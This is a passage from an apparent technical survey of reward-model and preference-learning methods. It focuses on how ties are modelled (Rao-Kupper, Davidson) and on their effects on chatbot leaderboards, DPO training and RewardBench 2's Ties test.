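| Ten possible rewards, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible rewards, by low point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked answers by mean score, so the improvement came from caution. Caution suits this test because people disagreed about harm. On a political question, it would penalise any answer that divides people, including one that a minority needs.

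The method also places everyone's rewards on one scale, which requires assuming that a low reward is equally bad for everyone. A large spread from its formula can mean either that groups disagree or that individuals choose inconsistently, because both push win rates towards one half.

### When the prompt states the preference

Some disagreement disappears if people say what they want. One user may ask for a short legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers, and a reward model can then give a high score to a different response for each. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models do this, using a benchmark of 1,097 cases. Each case has four responses to the same request, which differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the most suitable of the four, along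 with two paraphrases of the prompt.

A reward model that ignored the stated preference would pick the right response 25% of the time on average, the same as chance. The best of 24 reward models picked it about 49% of the time. On single pairs, where chance is 50%, the best accuracy was 70%. Reward models trained to output a score did better than language models trained with DPO. For example, Tulu 3's reward model ordered 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% for the DPO version of the same underlying model.

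Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the cases, so some of the intended answers may be debatable. The benchmark also doesn't sample real groups and tests only preferences about style. But the results suggest that asking users to state their preferences won't be enough, because current reward models often fail to use a preference even when the prompt contains it.

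## Ties, and groups that declare them differently

In the models in the earlier sections, every comparison has a winner, but judges often declare a tie. In the chatbot votes described below, between 20% and 40% of comparisons are ties. The Bradley-Terry formula gives ties zero probability, so an analyst must drop them, count each one as half a win for each side, or add a parameter to the model. When groups of judges declare ties at different rates, dropping ties or counting them as half-wins can make the groups appear to disagree about scores when they don't.

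### What a tie can mean

Suppose two chatbots answer the same prompt and a judge declares a tie.

| Reason for the tie | What follows about the scores |
|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | They are equal |
| The difference is too small to see | They are close |
| The question was easy and both answers are right | The answers are about equal, but the chatbots may not be |
| Both answers are bad | Both are low, though one may be much worse |
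| The judge cannot or will not compare them | Nothing |

Most datasets record all five as the same outcome. Even when a judge can give more detail, the analysis may discard it. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, let language-model judges answer "Both" or "Neither" when asked which response was more helpful. They then excluded these answers from their win rates, along with cases where a judge refused to evaluate offensive content.

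Some ties come from the judging procedure. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026), one judge model compared each pair of answers in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, the judge scored the answers separately, and equal scores counted as a tie. A coarse scoring scale produces many such ties.

### Two models of ties

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, describes differences too small to see. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the judge has a noisy impression of the difference between two items, but names a winner only if that difference exceeds a tie threshold, log θ. The three probabilities are

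P(i wins) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ),

P(j wins) = pⱼ / (θpᵢ + pⱼ),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)pᵢpⱼ / [(pᵢ + θpⱼ)(θpᵢ + pⱼ)].

When θ = 1, ties never occur and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equal items tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is 20% for θ = 1.5 and 50% for θ = 3.

Davidson's model, from 1970, has a different starting point. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain that Davidson wanted to keep a consequence of Luce's choice axiom, that the odds of *i* winning rather than *j* are pᵢ to pⱼ. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson also required the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Together these give

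P(i wins) = pᵢ / D, P(j wins) = pⱼ / D, P(tie) = ν√(pᵢpⱼ) / D,

where D = pᵢ + pⱼ + ν√(pᵢpⱼ). Equal items tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so ν = 2 gives 50%.

In both models, ties become rarer as the gap between the items grows, but more slowly in Davidson's. With θ = 3 and ν = 2, if the better item in a pair wins 98% of the comparisons that have a winner, the Rao-Kupper model predicts ties in 12% of all the pair's comparisons and Davidson's model predicts ties in 22%.

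### Fitting the tie parameter

Analysts usually fit θ or ν together with the scores, by maximum likelihood. If tᵢⱼ is the number of ties between *i* and *j*, the log-likelihood is the sum over pairs of

wᵢⱼ log P(i wins) + wⱼᵢ log P(j wins) + tᵢⱼ log P(tie).

The log-likelihood is concave in the scores and log θ (or log ν), so again any local maximum is a global maximum. For a single pair with *w* wins, *l* losses and *t* ties in *n* comparisons, the Rao-Kupper estimate is θ² = (n − w)(n − l)/(wl), and Davidson's is ν = t/√(wl).

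Davidson's log-likelihood is at its maximum when the expected number of ties equals the observed number and each item's wins plus half its ties equal the total the model expects. Davidson's model therefore counts a tie as half a win for each side, as the half-win shortcut does. The shortcut goes wrong because it matches these totals to a formula without ties. If judges compare every pair equally often, the two methods rank the items identically and differ only in the gaps between the items' estimated strengths.

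### Two groups with the same scores

Suppose two groups of judges follow the Rao-Kupper model and agree that A is twice as strong as B, a score gap of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The first group has θ = 1.5. The second is more reluctant to name a winner and has θ = 3. The table shows the expected results of 140 comparisons in each group:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 80 | 56 |
| B wins | 35 | 20 |
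| Ties | 25 | 64 |
| True score gap | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Apparent gap, ties dropped | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Apparent gap, ties as half-wins | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Both groups see the same difference between A and B, but the second group seems to see a larger one than the first if the analyst drops the ties, and a smaller one if the analyst counts them as half-wins.

Dropping ties exaggerates the gap because a threshold removes a larger share of the weaker item's wins. With no threshold, A would win about 93 of the 140 comparisons and B about 47. Raising θ to 3 turns 40% of A's wins and 57% of B's into ties. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the gap, because it treats every tie as evidence that the items are equal, even when the judge slightly favoured A.

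If T is the chance that equal items tie, dropping ties multiplies a small gap by about 1 + T, and counting them as half-wins multiplies it by about 1 − T². Counting ties as half-wins therefore distorts the gap less under this model, especially when ties are rare. At T = 20%, it shrinks the gap by 4%, while dropping ties inflates it by 20%.

An analyst with 140 comparisons per group could not distinguish the false difference of 0.20 from sampling noise. With 10,000 per group, the difference would be about five standard errors from zero, and the analyst would probably report it as a real disagreement.

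Under Davidson's model the advice reverses, and dropping ties is better than counting them as half-wins. The ratio of A's wins to B's is p_A/p_B whatever the value of ν, so dropping ties leaves the expected log-odds at 0.69 in both groups. Counting ties as half-wins multiplies small gaps by about 1 − T. If equal items tie 20% of the time in one group and 50% in the other, as above, the apparent gaps are 0.55 and 0.35.

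The correction therefore depends on which tie model is true, and votes on a single pair of items aren't enough to tell. Davidson's model also fits the counts in the table perfectly, with ν = 0.47 in the first group and 1.91 in the second, but it gives score gaps of 0.83 and 1.03. So analysts using different tie models would reach opposite conclusions from the same votes about whether the groups agree. To choose between the models, an analyst needs pairs with a range of gaps, which show how quickly ties become rarer as the gap grows.

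Whichever model the analyst chooses, each group needs its own tie parameter. A high θ may arise because judges need a large difference in value before they name a winner, or because they are consistent. If one group's judges are twice as consistent as another's but need the same difference in value, their score gaps and their log θ are both twice as large. The analyst could infer the groups' relative scales from their thresholds only if both groups needed the same difference in value, and the comparison data can't show whether they do.

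### Ties on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena's developers counted each tie as half a win. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared this rule with 29 other configurations, using about 1.37 million votes between 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. Six configurations were versions of Bradley-Terry, three of which dropped ties. Twelve were based on Rao-Kupper and twelve on Davidson. They differed in the number of tie parameters and in whether they allowed chatbots' performances to be correlated.

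The most flexible versions let the tie threshold differ from pair to pair. A separate threshold for each of the 3,455 pairs might overfit, so Ameli and colleagues built each pair's threshold by adding a contribution from each of the two chatbots. The table shows four of the configurations without correlations. The errors are typical differences between predicted and observed counts for a pair, with more weight on pairs that have more votes:

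| Model | Parameters | Error in ties | Error in wins | Log loss per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, one threshold | 130 | 103.5 | 48.2 | 1.0095 |
| Davidson, one tie parameter | 130 | 109.8 | 51.0 | 1.0100 |
| Rao-Kupper, pair thresholds | 2,709 | 16.8 | 34.3 | 1.0050 |
| Davidson, pair tie parameters | 2,709 | 17.2 | 37.7 | 1.0052 |

Allowing the threshold to vary reduced the error in ties about sixfold, so one tie parameter clearly does not describe all pairs of chatbots. But it reduced the log loss per vote by only about half a percent, and these figures come from the same votes used to fit the models. The Bradley-Terry versions have lower log losses only because they do not predict ties.

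The votes aren't much help in choosing a tie model either, because both one-parameter models fit the ties badly and Rao-Kupper's advantage nearly disappears once thresholds vary by pair. That advantage is 0.0005 per vote, or several hundred units of log-likelihood over the whole dataset, which would normally be enough to decide between the models.

The treatment of ties had less effect on the rankings. All 30 configurations ranked the chatbots similarly, especially at the top, and allowing correlations changed the order more than changing how ties were treated. A leaderboard that reports only ranks can therefore count ties as half-wins fairly safely. Doing so is riskier if readers interpret the score gaps as log-odds or compare them between groups of voters.

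Half-wins remain common. Huang and colleagues used them for their main results in 2026, with Davidson's model as a check. They also treat some patterns of ties as contradictions, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. But the Rao-Kupper model predicts this pattern. With θ = 3 and neighbouring items 0.8 apart, a tie is the most likely result for both A against B and B against C, at 44%, while A beats C 62% of the time.

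Their method discards the prompts whose results contain the most cycles, including cycles made partly of ties. They tested it on 20 language models by measuring how far the resulting rankings were from Chatbot Arena's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). Filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with one judge and from 0.083 to 0.070 with another. Part of this gain may come from removing prompts that do little to separate the models because they produce many ties, rather than from removing real contradictions.

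### What draws between chatbots signify

If a draw showed that two chatbots were equally good, it should help predict their later results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), using three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text conversations, 24,000 on web search and 30,000 on images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the votes were draws.

Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating the ratings after every vote and once leaving them unchanged after draws. Both versions still had to predict draws, and did so when the two expected win rates were close enough. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best when draws updated the ratings, which if anything favoured that version.

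Ignoring draws raised average accuracy, in relative terms, by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a Bradley-Terry system, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On the search votes, for example, the Bradley-Terry system's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come from having fewer updates.

This is evidence against moving two ratings closer together after a draw. It is weaker evidence that draws contain no information, since none of the systems used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson likelihood. TrueSkill comes closest to these, because it models a draw as a performance difference below a margin, and it gained the least from ignoring draws.

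A language model also rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 of the text queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Most other ratings made no clear difference. These results fit the idea that two chatbots often tie because both answered an easy factual question correctly.

Draws were about equally common at all gaps between the chatbots' ratings except the largest tenth, where they were 4% to 11% less common. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws depend more on the query than on whether the chatbots are equally good. But both tie models predict that small gaps have only a weak effect on draws. If equally good chatbots draw 35% of the time, a score gap of 0.5 lowers this to 33% under Rao-Kupper and 34% under Davidson. Errors in the ratings would flatten the relationship further.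 The finding does not rule out a threshold, though it suggests that the threshold should depend on the query.

### Ties in reward learning

Most preference datasets for language models require the judge to choose one response. If judges choose at random when they see no difference, each response wins half of the ties on average, which has the same effect as counting each tie as half a win for both.

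Liu and colleagues worked out the resulting error under the Rao-Kupper model. If the true reward gap is *d*, a Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data learns the gap

d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))].

The second term always shrinks the gap towards zero, by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3. The responses are still ranked correctly, so best-of-n selection is unaffected, but training with a KL penalty would move the model too little. If θ varies between prompts, the shrinkage does too.

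Their experiments, from 2024, are less convincing than the theorem. They applied a correction to human preference data with no recorded ties. A very small language model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5, the best of three values. Answers from a larger model trained with the correction beat answers from one trained with ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons according to one judge model and 54% according to another.

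At θ = 5, equally good responses would tie two thirds of the time. Yet when two language models were used to identify ties in the same dataset of over 160,000 pairs, one found 847 and the other 3,553. The correction also seems to work in the wrong direction. To undo the shrinkage, the loss should use P(win) + ½P(tie) as the predicted probability. The published algorithm instead enlarges the model's gap before applying the ordinary loss, so a smaller gap is enough to fit the data. The higher accuracy therefore does not show that the method recovered the true gaps.

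A dataset with recorded ties allows a more direct approach. In the Rao-Kupper model, the loss for a win is

−log σ(d − log θ),

which is Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of log θ. The probability of a tie is (θ² − 1) times the product of the two win probabilities, so apart from a constant, the loss for a tie is

−log σ(d − log θ) − log σ(−d − log θ).

A tie contributes to the loss as if each response had beaten the other by the margin. This loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal (d = 0), so training on a tie moves them closer together.

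Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO in 2024 and tested them on translation and summarization. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They set the tie parameter by assuming that equal responses tie half the time, which gives θ = 3 in one model and ν = 2 in the other, rather than estimating it from data.

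Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version labelled as the winner, made the trained models worse at both tasks. When the same pairs were added using either tie model, the trained models performed about as well as those trained by DPO on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model.

The tie models also improved the reward gaps. Chen and colleagues calculated each trained model's implied reward gap for new translation pairs. For tied pairs, the gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2 after DPO on clear pairs alone, and 1.3 after training with the Rao-Kupper loss. A gap of 13 implies near certainty about which translation is better, so DPO on clear pairs alone produced strong and essentially arbitrary preferences between equivalent translations. Accuracy at classifying pairs as clear or tied, with equal numbers of each, rose from 60% to 73%.

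In both studies, an automatic score or a language model determined every tied pair, rather than people, so the experiments can't show whether human ties fit the Rao-Kupper model, Davidson's model or neither.

### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

Many questions have several equally good answers, and a reward model should give those answers similar scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, tests this in its Ties section, which has 102 prompts written by hand with some help from AI models. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven right answers and many wrong ones.

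The score combines two requirements. Every right answer must get a higher reward than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the right ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "violet" 2.2 and "brown" 1.0. The right answers are at most 0.8 apart and the lowest is 1.2 above "brown", so the model meets both requirements. If "red" got 5.0 instead, every right answer would still be above "brown", but the spread of 2.8 would exceed the margin of 1.2.

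The other five parts of the benchmark check only whether the best response gets the highest reward. The Ties test also checks the relative size of the gaps between rewards, which matters in reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a meaningless reward difference of 0.5 between "red" and "green" multiplies the odds of writing "red" rather than "green" by about 148. GRPO can also amplify such differences when it divides by a small standard deviation.

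In the 2025 results, the best overall reward model scored 81.2 out of 100 on Ties, and two language models used as judges scored about 90. Some models that were good at picking the best response did much worse on Ties. One reward model with 4 billion parameters scored 96.6 on recognizing on-topic answers but 67.4 on Ties.

A reward model can do well on Ties without a tie model. Malik and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs with a winner, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The best one scored 62.4 with one training dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both combined. They do not explain the increase. Perhaps more varied comparisons left fewer accidental features, such as the choice of colour, that consistently predicted the winner.

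Ties scores correlated less than scores on most other parts of the benchmark with how well a reward model chose the best of 16 responses on standard tasks. This is unsurprising, because a reward model does equally well on those tasks whichever of two right answers it chooses. A fairer test would measure whether training with reward models that have high Ties scores produces language models with more varied answers, but Malik and colleagues did not run that test.

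RewardBench 2 is still in use. In September 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues) included it among five benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, part of a database of evaluations, lists 188 systems and describes the benchmark as not saturated. That description covers the whole benchmark, and the Ties test may have less room for improvement than harder parts such as following precise instructions, where the best score in 2025 was 66.3. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the 102 Ties cases because they do not fit its format of one right answer and three wrong ones, so reported averages for RewardBench 2 don't always include them.

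### Ties within a prompt and across prompts

A tie indicates that the gap between two responses to a prompt is small, but like any other comparison within a prompt, it doesn't determine the prompt's offset. Two tied poems may both be excellent, for example, while two tied answers to a tax question may both be wrong. The Ties test doesn't check offsets either, since adding a constant to all the rewards for "Name a color of the rainbow" doesn't affect whether either requirement is met. Checking offsets requires quality ratings from outside the comparisons, as in Poolwise.

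Losses that centre every pair of rewards on zero, like those described earlier, fix the offsets only by assumption. When Wang and colleagues train their reward model on pairs alone, part of the loss centres each pair on zero and pulls the two rewards towards targets one point apart. A near-tie and an obvious win therefore get the same targets.

Comparisons between prompts can link the offsets, but a judge who has to choose between a poem and a tax answer may press the tie button because the question seems meaningless. Suppose 100 of 200 such comparisons are refusals recorded as ties, and the poems win 75 of the other 100. Counting the refusals as half-wins gives the poems an average lead of 0.51, while dropping them gives 1.10. Dropping them is better if judges refuse for reasons unrelated to quality. If judges refuse mainly when the two answers seem about equally good, some of the refusals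 are really ties, and dropping them exaggerates the lead.

Separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "cannot compare" would remove much of this ambiguity. The first two would also provide evidence of how good a prompt's responses are in absolute terms, which ordinary comparisons don't. If judges apply the same standard to poems and tax answers, a prompt with many "both good" verdicts should have a higher offset than one with many "both bad" verdicts.
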